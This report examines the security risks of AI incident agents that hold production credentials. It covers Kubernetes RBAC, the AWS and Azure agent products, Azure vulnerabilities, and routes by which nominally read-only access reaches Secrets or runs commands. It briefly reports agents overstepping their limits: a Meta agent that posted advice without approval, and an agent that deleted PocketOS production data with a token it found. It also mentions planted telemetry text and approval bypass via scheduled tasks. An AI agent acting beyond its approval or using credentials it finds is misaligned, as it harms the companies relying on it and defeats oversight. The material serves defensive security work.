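# AI agents with privileged credentials in infrastructure operations: risks and safeguards

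## Why do AI agents hold credentials to production systems?

An incident agent is a program, built on a large language model, that calls tools to investigate faults in running computer systems and may also repair them. Amazon and Microsoft both sell one, and some companies build their own. The agent needs credentials, which are keys or tokens that identify it to other systems and determine what it may do there. These credentials give it access to production systems, the ones that serve a company's customers. They often let the agent do more than the employee asking it a question could do alone. This difference, the authority gap, makes incident agents a distinct security problem.

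### Production, pipelines and clusters

Engineers call the systems that real customers use "production". New code usually gets there through a DevOps pipeline, a chain of automated steps that joins software development to operations. A developer submits a change, a build server packages it, tests run, and the last step installs the package on the production machines. That last step needs a credential too, so programs had production access before language models existed. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* lists pipelines among the ordinary uses of non-human accounts.

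Much production software runs on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one system. Kubernetes is a common open source platform for managing clusters. It runs programs in pods, each of which holds one or more containers (packaged programs). People, the cluster's own components and outside software all communicate through the Kubernetes API server, which lets them query or change the cluster's state. Anyone or any program with a credential that the server accepts can therefore inspect or change whatever the credential's permissions cover, without logging in to individual machines.

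Incident work needs this access because the source code alone rarely shows why a service has slowed down. Engineers also need telemetry, the records that a running system makes about itself. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in IT operations, divide telemetry into metrics (measurements such as processor use), logs (records of events) and traces (the path of one request through several services). Engineers then compare the telemetry with current settings and recent changes. They need live data for this, since a copy from last week can't explain a fault that began ten minutes ago.

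InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes*, a practitioners' account, gives the example of an on-call engineer who receives three hundred alerts at two in the morning. The engineer opens six dashboards, forms a hypothesis, fetches logs, finds the hypothesis wrong and starts again. Three hours later the cause turns out to be a changed firewall rule, which made applications time out and exhausted the database's connections. An agent that takes over this search has to log in to every system the engineer would have consulted.

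Language models suit operations work because so much of the material is text. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier machine-learning tools needed heavily prepared data, worked for one software system and did one task at a time, whereas a language model can read raw logs and call other tools. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) adds that the information an operator needs often exists but is hard to find because it is scattered across many tools under inconsistent names.

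### What a role allows

Kubernetes commonly controls its callers through role-based access control (RBAC): an identity may do only what the roles assigned to it allow. A role is a short list of rules, and each rule pairs resources (kinds of object in the cluster) with verbs (operations on them). The example role "pod-reader" in Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* has a single rule:

- **Resource:** pods
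- **Verbs:** get, list, watch
- **Namespace:** default

The "get" permission lets a caller fetch one pod's description by name, "list" fetches all of them, and "watch" streams changes as they happen. An account with this role can see which pods are running and which keep crashing. It cannot remove a pod so that Kubernetes starts a new one, because that requires "delete". It would also need "patch" to change an existing object and "create" to add one. It cannot read the pods' logs either, because Kubernetes treats them as a separate resource, "pods/log", which the role would have to name.

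A namespace is a section of a cluster, often one team's or one application's. A Role applies inside a single namespace, while a ClusterRole can cover all namespaces, as well as objects that belong to none, such as the cluster's machines. Neither takes effect until an administrator uses a binding to attach it to a person, a group or a program's account. A ClusterRole's permissions apply in one namespace if it is attached with a RoleBinding, and across the whole cluster if it is attached with a ClusterRoleBinding. An agent with pod-reader's three harmless-looking verbs and a cluster-wide binding can read every team's pods.

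Kubernetes role-based access control (RBAC) has no deny rule, so an account can do everything that any of its roles allows. Suppose an administrator lets an agent read pods across the cluster and later wants to keep it out of the payroll namespace. RBAC has no way to make an exception for payroll, so the administrator has to remove the cluster-wide binding and write a separate one for each namespace the agent may still see. A wildcard in place of the resource names also covers kinds of object added later. Kubernetes' built-in "view" role leaves out Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and tokens, because anyone who reads them may be able to act as other accounts.

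### The accounts that agents use

People log in under user accounts. An agent acts under an account of its own, the agent identity, whose form depends on the platform.

An AI agent in a Kubernetes cluster uses a service account, which belongs to one namespace and starts with almost no permissions. An administrator adds permissions by binding roles to the account. Kubernetes gives the agent's pod a short-lived token and renews it automatically, and the agent attaches the token to each request.

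On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the agent uses an IAM role, a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited session. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* explains that in Amazon's product, each "Agent Space" (the accounts, clusters and tools that one agent may reach) has its own role, with permission to read metrics, logs, database descriptions and the history of API calls. From that role, the agent can take on further roles in the company's other AWS accounts. For Kubernetes clusters, it gets a separate access entry with a read-only policy, which an administrator can limit to chosen namespaces.

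Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent runs under a managed identity, an account that Azure creates along with the agent and whose secrets the customer never handles. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the customer picks the groups of resources that the agent should manage and one of two permission levels, Reader or Privileged. Privileged adds roles that can modify the kinds of resources found in those groups. Even Reader allows some changes, because at both levels the identity also receives the Monitoring Contributor role for the whole subscription (the container for a customer's Azure resources), which lets the agent close alerts and update monitoring settings.

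A single agent often needs several credentials at once. The team in InfoQ's account ran an agent in one container that reached four or five separate domains, including log storage, network monitoring and the language model's own API. In an April 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in non-human identities, which include accounts like the agent's. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) cites that figure in its report on AWS IAM for Agents, a new service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity.

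### One incident from alert to repair

AWS re:Post describes an incident in a sample online shop made of five services. The product catalogue takes eight to ten seconds to load instead of the usual one or two. An agent works on such a case in a loop and uses a credential in nearly every iteration.

1. **Alert.** A monitoring alarm starts the investigation. In the set-up that Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes, a small program fetches a signing secret from a vault, signs the alarm and sends it to the agent. The secret is the first credential, and it shows that the alarm came from the company's own monitoring.
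2. **First tool calls.** The agent looks up the pods in the catalogue's namespace and the machines they run on. It uses its access entry for the cluster.
3. **Further rounds.** The agent fetches measurements for each container from CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, under its AWS role. It then examines the deployment's specification and resource limits through the cluster's API. The result of each call goes back to the model, which picks the next one.
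4. **Diagnosis.** Sidecars, helper containers that run beside the main program in the same pod, are using up resource limits and throttling the main container. Measurements for the pod as a whole would have missed this, since the limits apply to each container separately. To post the finding in Slack or a ticketing system, the agent needs another credential.
5. **Remediation.** The agent proposes a change that should end the incident. If the cure is a new resource limit, carrying it out takes "patch" on the deployment, which a read-only access entry does not include. Either an engineer makes the change, or the agent gets a stronger credential.

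A fixed script makes only the calls its author wrote, so an administrator can read it and grant exactly the permissions it needs. An agent chooses its calls at run time, partly from text it has just read, some of which an outsider may have planted in the logs (telemetry injection). In InfoQ's account, one investigation might need only the log service, while another moved from network data to security events to a map of the system. The team found it could not write a network policy in advance because it could not predict what the agent would consult. That uncertainty pushes administrators towards granting broad permissions.

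### Investigating, acting with approval and acting alone

Bilal and colleagues describe autonomy as a ladder. They define each rung, $\mathcal{A}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}}, \mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}}, \mathcal{G}_k)$, by the agent's tools for reading, its tools for making changes, and its gates, which are checks that the agent cannot bypass, such as a human approval or a test of the change on a small part of the system. On this view, an agent's autonomy is determined by its permissions and the checks around them, not by the model's intelligence.

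Some agents only investigate. Amazon's product starts out this way, with read-only actions on by default and actions that create or modify resources off, according to AWS's *What's new*. Such an agent's findings can still lead to a change in production. In one AWS example, the agent's plan goes to a coding agent, Kiro CLI, which edits the code and opens a pull request (a proposed change for a colleague to review). Once an engineer approves it, the pipeline deploys the fix. In a design like this, the investigating agent needs no write access to production because the pipeline already has it.

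Other agents act after approval. Since 25 August 2026, AWS customers have been able to switch on "directed actions", in which an operator asks for a change and the agent carries it out under a second role with more permissions. According to Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, every directed action needs an operator's approval, and its credentials cover only the approved operation. AWS's *Document history* shows that by 2 December operators could run a whole repair plan one stage at a time and roll back its changes. Azure SRE Agent at the Reader level instead asks an administrator to lend it their permissions for the task.

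InfoQ's practitioners let an agent make routine repairs without approval only in the last of four phases. The agent first works in "shadow mode", where engineers check its diagnoses afterwards. It then advises the engineer on call, and next makes low-risk repairs with approval. Finally, it handles routine incidents alone and escalates those where its confidence is low. The code stays the same throughout, but the service account and its permissions change. In the team's sample configuration, the permissions go from "get", "list" and "watch" to a set that includes "patch" and "delete". Before the final phase, the team wants at least 100 approved repairs, with a success rate above 99%.

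There is little published evidence for that final step. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 evaluated operational systems. One was a read-only assistant, seven could query tools and analyse the results, and five could propose changes or carry out limited ones. None demonstrated broad, independently checked control without a human, and no evaluation covered the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. Companies often publish nothing about the agents they run internally, so more autonomous ones may well be in use.

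### Products and their use

Amazon's agent became generally available on 31 March 2026, and AWS (2026) announced that it could investigate applications on Azure and on a customer's own machines as well as on AWS. In November AWS extended the agent's possible reach by letting customers connect an entire organisational unit, a group of accounts, rather than connecting accounts one at a time. At the company's re:Invent conference in December the agent became AWS Ops Agent, which MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) calls the next evolution of AWS DevOps Agent. Most documentation and reporting from 2026 uses the older name.

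Monitoring companies have agents too. New Relic (2026) has linked Autopilot, its group of incident agents, to Amazon's so that they can investigate together. DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution* lists telemetry, API call histories and IAM policies, which set out who may do what, among the data they exchange. The link is in public preview.

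Most performance figures come from the vendors. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon says its agent cut the time to resolve an incident by up to 75% in preview and found the root cause with 94% accuracy. InfoQ also reports that many developers on Reddit asked who is accountable when the agent makes a mistake. Sandro and Tobi, who write a newsletter on AWS, tested the agent and found it good at investigating, at roughly $30 per hour of active time, but after one test they warned readers not to follow its recommendations blindly.

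The number of companies that run an incident agent is harder to establish. Among the customers that AWS presents, Western Governors University has the agent in production and T-Mobile is still piloting it. AWS also cites a July 2026 finding by the market research firm IDC that 95% of enterprises had at least one agent-enabled workflow in production, but this covers agents of every kind. In June, an IDC analyst quoted in TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles* placed agents that find and fix security flaws, a related group of products, at the "early adopter/early majority stage". Incident agents are probably at a similar point, though neither IDC source covers them separately.

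## What can a person with read-only access see or do through the agent?

A person with read-only access can often see more through an incident agent than through their own account, because the agent looks things up under its own identity. Whether they can also change anything depends mostly on who has to approve the agent's actions. In Azure SRE Agent, an ordinary user can start diagnostics that run with the agent's permissions, but repairs to Azure resources normally need an administrator's approval.

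### The authority gap

The authority gap is what a person can see or cause through the agent but could not see or do with their own permissions. Let $P(u)$ be the set of things that person $u$ may do without the agent. Let $R(u,g)$ be the part of agent $g$'s permissions that $u$ can set in motion or see the results of. The gap is $R(u,g)$ minus $P(u)$:

$$\text{Gap}(u,g) = R(u,g) \setminus P(u)$$

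The reading gap is the information that a person with read-only access can get only through the agent, and the acting gap is the changes they can make only through it.

Suppose a cluster has two namespaces, shop and payroll. An engineer may view pods in shop. The agent may view pods and logs in both namespaces and restart pods in shop. The company lets the engineer ask the agent anything, but only an administrator can approve a restart.

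- **$P(u)$:** view pods in shop
- **$R(u,g)$:** view pods and logs in shop and payroll
- **Reading gap:** logs in shop, and both pods and logs in payroll
- **Acting gap:** empty

If the company drops the approval rule, restarting pods in shop becomes part of $R(u,g)$ and the acting gap is no longer empty. The gap also differs from person to person. For example, an administrator who can already read everything in both namespaces has no reading gap with this agent.

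The formula treats a permission as either in the set or out of it, but in practice access can be partial. An engineer who learns from the agent that payroll is slow because a password expired has not read the payroll logs. However, the person who made the request can ask follow-up questions and get the agent to quote the log lines it relied on, so a summary may reveal almost as much to them as the log. Someone who can only open finished investigations sees only what earlier users got the agent to reveal.

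A company may want the agent to read some things that its users can't. If the agent gives a first responder a sound diagnosis at night, that person doesn't need standing access to the payroll database, so fewer people hold credentials for it. AWS also warns that an agent with very narrow access may miss causes in supporting infrastructure, such as networks and data stores. An agent that is useful across many services will therefore tend to have more read access than most of the engineers who use it. This becomes a problem when the company has deliberately kept the payroll logs from an engineer and then gives that engineer an agent that can read them.

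### Hardy's compiler

Programs that use their own authority at someone else's request caused trouble long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive its debugging output.
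2. Engineers had made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in SYSX, so they gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory.
3. Tymshare's billing file was in SYSX too. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
4. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

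Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, which were its licence for SYSX and the permissions of the user who ran it. The compiler was supposed to write statistics under the licence and debugging output under the user's permissions, but it had no way to tell the operating system which applied. A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the licence.

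The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and might gain more. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Users can only pass on capabilities they hold, so the Tymshare user, who held none for the billing file, could not have passed one to the compiler.

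Much of this also applies to incident agents. An engineer who asks why payroll is slow has chosen the target, as the Tymshare user did. The platform checks whether the agent's identity may read the payroll logs. It may, so the platform returns them, regardless of the engineer's own permissions.

Most of the differences between the agent and the compiler make the agent harder to secure. The compiler received its user's authority on every run, whereas Azure SRE Agent normally works with only its own. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* says that the agent uses its managed identity if that has the necessary role, and otherwise asks to borrow a person's permissions through on-behalf-of authorization. Hardy instead wanted the compiler to use its user's authority for anything it did on the user's behalf, so that the attempt to open the billing file would fail.

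The compiler also wrote files at a limited number of points in its code, so a programmer could in principle label each with the right authority. But an agent composes its calls as it goes, and one log query may serve both the engineer's question and a wider investigation. The Tymshare user had to know the name of the billing file, whereas an engineer can describe what they want and let the agent find it.

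### Azure SRE Agent's user roles

Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes three layers of control. User roles determine what a person may do with the agent, run modes determine whether the agent asks before it acts, and the agent's own permissions determine which Azure resources it can reach. There are four user roles:

- **SRE Agent Reader** is for auditors and others who need to see the agent's work. They can view it but cannot send the agent a message.
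- **SRE Agent Standard User** is for first responders and other engineers who diagnose faults. They can chat with the agent, run diagnostics and request repairs.
- **SRE Agent Author** is for engineers who customise the agent. They write custom agents and response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a kind of incident, but they cannot chat or approve actions.
- **SRE Agent Administrator** is for managers and incident commanders. They approve actions and control the agent's settings.

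Microsoft also uses the name "Reader" for an ordinary Azure role and for the lower of the agent's two permission levels. A person can be an SRE Agent Reader while the agent has Privileged permissions.

Rights over Azure resources are separate from rights within the agent. Someone who owns the whole subscription but has only the Author role in the agent can't chat with it. The separation matters more when a person has little access to the resources but a useful role in the agent.

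An older Microsoft guide, written when there were three roles, gives an example. A first-line engineer with the Standard User role asks why an app on Azure Functions, a service that runs small programs, has connection failures. The agent runs diagnostics under its managed identity, which has privileged rights over the app, and finds that the app's storage connection string is invalid. This engineer also has the Contributor role on Azure Functions and could probably have found the fault without the agent. But the only limit Microsoft gives on the diagnostics is the managed identity's role, so a colleague with the same role in the agent but no rights over the app would presumably get the same answer.

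The table compares the two roles that cannot approve or configure anything important, for an agent that asks before it changes Azure resources.

| | SRE Agent Reader | SRE Agent Standard User |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | The agent's conversations, incidents and logs, along with its documents, response plans and settings | The same, plus scheduled tasks and answers to their own questions |
| Can cause without approval | Nothing | Diagnostics under the agent's identity, scheduled tasks, new documents in the knowledge base, new connections to code repositories |
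| Can cause if an administrator approves | Nothing | Changes to Azure resources |
| Cannot do | Send a message or request an action | Approve an action, create a custom agent, delete resources |

An SRE Agent Reader gains no ability to act through the agent, but can read information beyond their own permissions if it appears in other people's conversations with it. For example, if a database administrator has had the agent examine failed payments, an auditor with this role can open that conversation and read whatever the agent quoted from the payment logs. A Standard User gains access to more information because they can ask the agent their own questions.

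### What approval closes and what it leaves open

Requiring an Administrator's approval prevents much of what a person with read-only access could otherwise do through the agent. Microsoft's *Run Modes* explains that an agent in Review mode proposes an operation on Azure infrastructure and waits for an Administrator to click "Approve". In Autonomous mode, it acts at once and reports afterwards. If a Standard User asks a Review-mode agent to restart a service, the agent only proposes the restart. The user can't bypass approval by lending the agent their own permissions, because Microsoft lets only Administrators do that.

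The actions that require approval can be far-reaching. Microsoft says the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions cover, so a Privileged agent may be able to reconfigure most of what it manages.

Requiring approval for fixes leaves the reading gap open. In Microsoft's example, the agent ran its diagnostics and told the engineer the result, and an administrator became involved only when the engineer asked for a fix. A company could also require approval for each query, but an investigation consists largely of queries, and someone would have to stay up to approve them.

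In Review mode, the agent can also send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query data sources outside Azure without approval. An email can disclose what the agent has read to people who have no role in the agent, even though it changes nothing in production. Administrators can add rules for individual tools that allow a call, block it or require approval.

Standard Users can create, edit and delete scheduled tasks, which are instructions that the agent carries out at set times. New agents start in Review mode, but scheduled tasks and incident response plans default to Autonomous. As a safeguard, Microsoft prevents a Standard User who creates a task through the API from giving it a mode above the agent's global mode. If the global mode is Review, the new task needs approval before it changes Azure resources.

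If the global mode is Autonomous, a Standard User can create a task that makes changes without approval, and the task runs under the managed identity. With a Privileged agent, the changes that user can make only through the agent could then include most of what the identity can change. Even with a Reader-level agent, the task could close alerts across the subscription.

The safeguard also applies only when a task is created. An Administrator can create an Autonomous task on a Review-mode agent, and the task stays Autonomous through later edits and runs. Microsoft lists editing tasks among a Standard User's permissions and mentions no exception for tasks that an Administrator created. If the product makes no exception either, a Standard User could rewrite such a task's instructions and the agent would carry them out without approval. This is an inference from the documented rules, and a company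 that relies on approval would do well to test it on its own agent.

Standard Users can also influence repairs by uploading documents to the agent's knowledge base, which the agent consults when it decides on a repair. In Microsoft's example, the same symptom leads to a restart in one case and to extra capacity in another, depending on the evidence and the recommendations in the knowledge base. If a Standard User uploads a mistaken repair guide, it may therefore affect how the agent handles an incident that a colleague or an alarm raises weeks later. An Administrator would still see the proposed repair in Review mode, but under an Autonomous response plan nobody would see it until after the agent had acted.

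$R(u,g)$ should therefore include what a person can cause through tasks and documents, as well as what they can get by asking the agent directly. An administrator who considers only the chat window will underestimate $R(u,g)$.

### How AWS divides the same permissions

AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* also distinguishes what users may do in the agent's web app from the agent's own permissions to investigate resources. AWS supplies a ready-made policy for web app users, *AIDevOpsOperatorAppAccessPolicy* (2026), which grants about thirty permissions, all for either the agent or AWS Support. They let an engineer start a chat, open an investigation, read the results and edit shared knowledge, but not open a log or list servers directly. If an engineer has only this policy, almost everything the agent reports is information the engineer could not read directly.

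A person with read-only access to the agent can see how it reached its conclusions, as well as the conclusions themselves. AWS's sample read-only policy includes the agent's journal, which records its reasoning steps, its actions and the data sources it consulted. AWS says the agent does not filter personal data out of its summaries, and advises customers to remove such data before it reaches the logs. Otherwise the agent's summary could show an email address from an error message to an employee who has no access to the log itself.

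AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?* explains that an Agent Space also determines which users can work with the agent. Customers choose these users separately from the accounts the space covers, so they can admit an engineer to a space that covers accounts the engineer cannot open. To find out how much more the agent can reach than the engineer can, an administrator has to start from the policies on the agent's roles. The web app's resource map is a poor guide because, according to AWS, it omits some resources the agent can reach and may show others the agent cannot examine.

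Users who share an Agent Space can also see much of each other's work. Takayama (2026), in *I checked what is shared and what is not shared between users*, signed in to a single Agent Space under two different roles. Chats stayed private unless their owner created a link, and so did files that the agent produced in a chat. Both users could see incident investigations, recommendations, custom agents and knowledge. Either could redirect an investigation that the other had started, or edit the other's custom agents. Chats are therefore more private on AWS than on Azure, where an SRE Agent Reader can view other people's conversations. Takayama tested only the web app. The permission to list journal records also covers chats, so someone who calls the API directly may be able to see more.

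The acting gap on AWS used to be small because the agent could write little more than tickets and support cases. Directed actions have widened it. Azure lets only Administrators approve actions, whereas AWS's ready-made policy for ordinary web app users lets them approve a mitigation plan. In Classmethod's test, one person asked the agent to restore a missing network route and clicked "Approve", and the route appeared. If that person's own AWS account could not have added the route, the change falls within the acting gap. An approval step can close the gap if an administrator must approve the change, but not if the requester can approve it.

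### Two flaws in Azure SRE Agent

These comparisons assume that the product enforces its own rules. On 2 April 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw, listed in a public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-32173, that let people outside a customer's organisation watch the agent's live stream. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) places the fault in the agent gateway's SignalR hub. SignalR is Microsoft's software for sending live updates to connected users, and the hub did not properly authenticate users who connected.

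Microsoft rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10, assuming an attacker who has no privileges, needs no help from a user and faces no special difficulty. It rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity and availability as zero. An outsider's own permissions, $P(u)$, were empty, so the reading gap was everything the flaw let them read, and there was no acting gap. Microsoft also rated the harm as extending beyond the faulty component, which makes sense because an incident agent's stream can carry details from every system it examines.

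Microsoft runs the service and had an official fix by the time of the record. On 3 April CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted no exploitation, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack. The lack of noted exploitation is only partly reassuring, because an eavesdropper changes nothing in the customer's systems and the customer may have had little to notice.

A flaw that Microsoft published on 6 August also affected the acting gap. *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a missing authorization check that let someone with legitimate access raise their own privileges. The flaw's severity score was 9.9 out of 10, and the breakdown in Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) shows that an attacker needed only low privileges and could seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability.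 The one-sentence public description does not specify which user role would have been enough. If the Standard User role was enough, the boundary between it and the Administrator role gave no protection while the flaw existed.

### Meta's forum post

In March 2026 an agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure without any flaw of this kind. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* describes what happened, based on internal communications and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval.

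The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. This exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, and more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. Clayton added that the post was labeled as automated, and that the engineer who acted on it could have avoided the exposure with more knowledge or further checks.

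The "confused deputy" label fits this incident badly because nobody gained authority they lacked. The agent exceeded its instructions when it posted, but the engineer who ran it could presumably have posted the same text. The employee made the change that caused the exposure under their own permissions. In the published accounts, the agent contributed only advice to that change.

If the employee is treated as the deputy instead, the case fits Hardy's pattern only in part. An agent without authority over the data chose the action, and led an employee who had that authority to carry it out. But the Tymshare compiler opened the billing file because it could not indicate whose authority it was using. The Meta employee did not have that problem. They were entitled to make the change and misjudged its effect, as they might have done after bad advice from a colleague.

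The authority gap does not capture the incident either. The engineers who could suddenly see the data got access through changed settings, not through the agent, so subtracting their permissions from the agent's would have given no warning. Denying the agent write access to the forum could have stopped the unapproved post. But if the engineer had read the same wrong advice and passed it on, no limit on the agent's credentials would have helped. Someone would have had to check how the change would affect access before the employee made it.

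## How safe is an agent that can only read?

An agent with read-only access is much safer than one that can also change production, but it can still do harm. It may read a password that allows changes. In Kubernetes, some permissions that appear to be read-only let their holder run commands. Data the agent reads can also leave the company's systems. Administrators therefore have to decide what the agent may read, as well as deny it write access.

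### What the advice achieves

Vendors commonly advise customers to give an incident agent only read permissions. AWS gives this advice to customers who write their own policies for DevOps Agent, and also tells them to include only the services their applications use and to name individual actions instead of using wildcards. Its sample policy allows eight actions, all of which fetch measurements, logs or descriptions.

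Read-only permissions restrict an agent regardless of what the model decides. An instruction such as "never delete a database" works only if the model follows it. If the agent's role lacks permission to delete, the platform rejects the request, whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker misled it. The same limit applies to anyone who steals the agent's credentials.

A wrong diagnosis can still lead to damage if a person acts on it, as the exposure at Meta showed. The advice also relies on the agent having no authority beyond its role and on a permission such as "get" only returning data, neither of which is always the case.

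### Credentials in what the agent reads

Kubernetes clusters usually keep passwords and tokens in Secrets, and all three reading verbs ("get", "list" and "watch") expose them. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that "watch" reveals the contents of Secrets and that "list" returns the contents of every Secret listed, though an administrator might expect only names. The values are encoded in base64, which anyone can reverse. Some Secrets hold tokens for service accounts, and Kubernetes' *Secrets* still documents an older type of token that never expires.

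Without access to Secrets, an agent can miss useful information about an incident. Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters, stores its release records in Secrets by default. An agent with the built-in "view" role therefore can't list Helm releases, although a recent release is an obvious possible cause of an incident. Helm's documentation describes an extra role that lets human users read Secrets. For an agent, a small tool that returns only release names, versions and dates would be safer.

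Credentials also turn up outside Secrets. If a developer writes a password directly into a pod's specification, anyone who may "get" the pod can read it. If the specification refers to a Secret instead, the reader sees only the Secret's name. The running program still has the password, often as an environment variable, and Datadog warns that debugging tools often capture those variables. An error report that prints a program's settings can put the password in the logs. The Kubernetes documentation advises developers not to log secret data, but RBAC cannot enforce this.

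Cloud accounts have the same problem. Two actions in AWS's sample policy fetch the settings, including environment variables, of functions on Lambda, its service for running small programs.

A credential that the agent finds is a second identity with its own permissions. The agent's role does not limit it, because the system that receives the credential checks only what that credential allows. Let $A_0$ be what the agent's own identity may do, $C(A)$ the credentials that someone with permissions $A$ can read, and $P(c)$ what credential $c$ allows. Each round of reading can add permissions:

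$$A_{n+1} = A_n \cup \bigcup_{c \in C(A_n)} P(c)$$

The agent's possible reach is everything its role allows, plus everything allowed by the credentials it can find, including those it finds by using other credentials. Suppose its role lets it read pods and logs in the shop namespace, which we call $A_0$, and a crashing service prints its database password to the log. $A_1$ then includes changing the database. If a table in that database holds a token for the company's payment provider, $A_2$ includes whatever the token allows, perhaps issuing refunds. An administrator who reviews only the agent's role will see $A_0$ but not the access added by the password and the token.

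An agent that finds a credential can use it only if it has a suitable tool, such as a command line or a general web client. The agent that deleted production data at the software company PocketOS used a token it had found. If every tool attaches its own fixed credential, the agent cannot use a password it finds, but it may still include the password in its report, where a person can copy it.

### "Get" permissions that run commands

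Engineers often run commands inside a pod to find a fault. They do this through the API server, where RBAC treats it as a separate resource, "pods/exec". For years, the read permission "get" could be enough to run a command, even though commands can change or destroy data and an administrator would expect them to need "create".

This happened because Kubernetes checked permission for the request that opened a command session but not for the command that followed. A command session needs a connection that carries data in both directions, and WebSocket is a common protocol for this. Every WebSocket connection opens with an HTTP GET request, the type a browser sends to fetch a page, and Kubernetes translates GET into the "get" permission.

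Red Hat's *RBAC rule "get *" or "get pods/exec" allows exec into Pods* documents that on OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes product, a role with only "get", "list" and "watch" permissions on all resources let users run commands in pods. Red Hat's feature request *Additional authorization to WebSocket stream* notes that customers might find this confusing and proposes a further check.

The problem spread when Kubernetes moved its command-line tool to WebSocket from an older protocol whose opening request counted as "create". According to Kubernetes' *KEP-4006*, the design document for that move, roles meant only for viewing could let people run commands, attach to running programs and forward network ports. Version 1.35 added a check for "create" in all three cases. The check is on by default, but operators can switch it off while they update their roles. The problem affected roles with a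 wildcard but not those that named only "pods", because "pods/exec" is a separate resource.

A similar route remains open through the kubelet, the program that starts and supervises containers on each machine in a cluster. Monitoring tools use the kubelet's API, which can also run commands. Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024) explains that a tool needed a broad permission called "nodes/proxy" just to list a machine's pods or check its health. The same permission covers running commands.

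The kubelet, too, checks only the opening GET request of a WebSocket connection, so an account with just "get" on nodes/proxy can run commands in any container on the machine. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* now warns that this "is not a read-only permission". Helton, a security researcher who published the problem in January 2026, found that if the caller connects directly to the kubelet, the cluster's audit log records the permission check but not the command.

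Helton found 69 Helm charts, which are packages for installing software on Kubernetes, that mention the permission. They include charts from Datadog, Grafana and New Relic, and one for the agent of Komodor, which makes Kubernetes troubleshooting software. Some charts request the permission only if the customer turns on an option. An incident agent could get the permission from its own chart or by finding the token of a monitoring tool that has it.

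The Kubernetes security team told Helton that the behaviour was intended and would not be listed as a vulnerability. It argued that requiring both "get" and "create" would take coordinated changes in the kubelet and the API server, and that the result would be brittle and possibly incomplete. The team preferred to make nodes/proxy unnecessary by giving monitoring tools narrower permissions. Helton replied that Kubernetes had just added a similar check for pods/exec, and that narrower permissions would leave nodes/proxy as dangerous as before.

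The narrower permissions became a permanent part of Kubernetes with version 1.36 in April 2026. A monitoring tool can now list a machine's pods with "nodes/pods" alone. The kubelet checks for the narrow permission first and then falls back to nodes/proxy, so existing tools keep working (Kubernetes, 2026). The fallback supports Helton's objection, since an account that already has "get" on nodes/proxy can still run commands. The project expects it may eventually deprecate nodes/proxy for monitoring. Until then, the new permissions protect only clusters whose administrators and vendors have removed the old permission.

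The kubelet also has to enforce these permissions. By default, it allows every authenticated request, so an administrator should confirm that it checks each one's authorization with the API server. Common installation tools configure this check.

### Creating a pod to read a Secret

Adding permission to create pods to a read-only role can expose Secrets, even if the role was written to exclude them. A team might add this permission so that the agent can start a temporary pod to test whether one service can reach another. According to the Kubernetes documentation, anyone who can create pods in a namespace can read its Secrets, because a new pod can mount any of them. The pod can also run under any service account in the namespace and use that account's permissions. Permission to create a Deployment has the same effect, because a Deployment creates pods.

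Permission to "patch" an existing Deployment also exposes Secrets, since a patch can change which Secrets the Deployment's pods mount. A repair role that can patch Deployments but has no permission to read Secrets therefore protects them less than it appears to.

Kubernetes advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and to separate resources that need different levels of trust. A company that wants its agent to test connections could give it a separate namespace for test pods, with no valuable Secrets or powerful service accounts.

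### Where the information goes next

RBAC controls who may fetch information from the cluster, but not where it goes afterwards. If another company hosts the agent's language model, the log lines the agent fetches go to that company. The agent then posts its findings in a chat channel or ticket, where people without access to the logs may read them.

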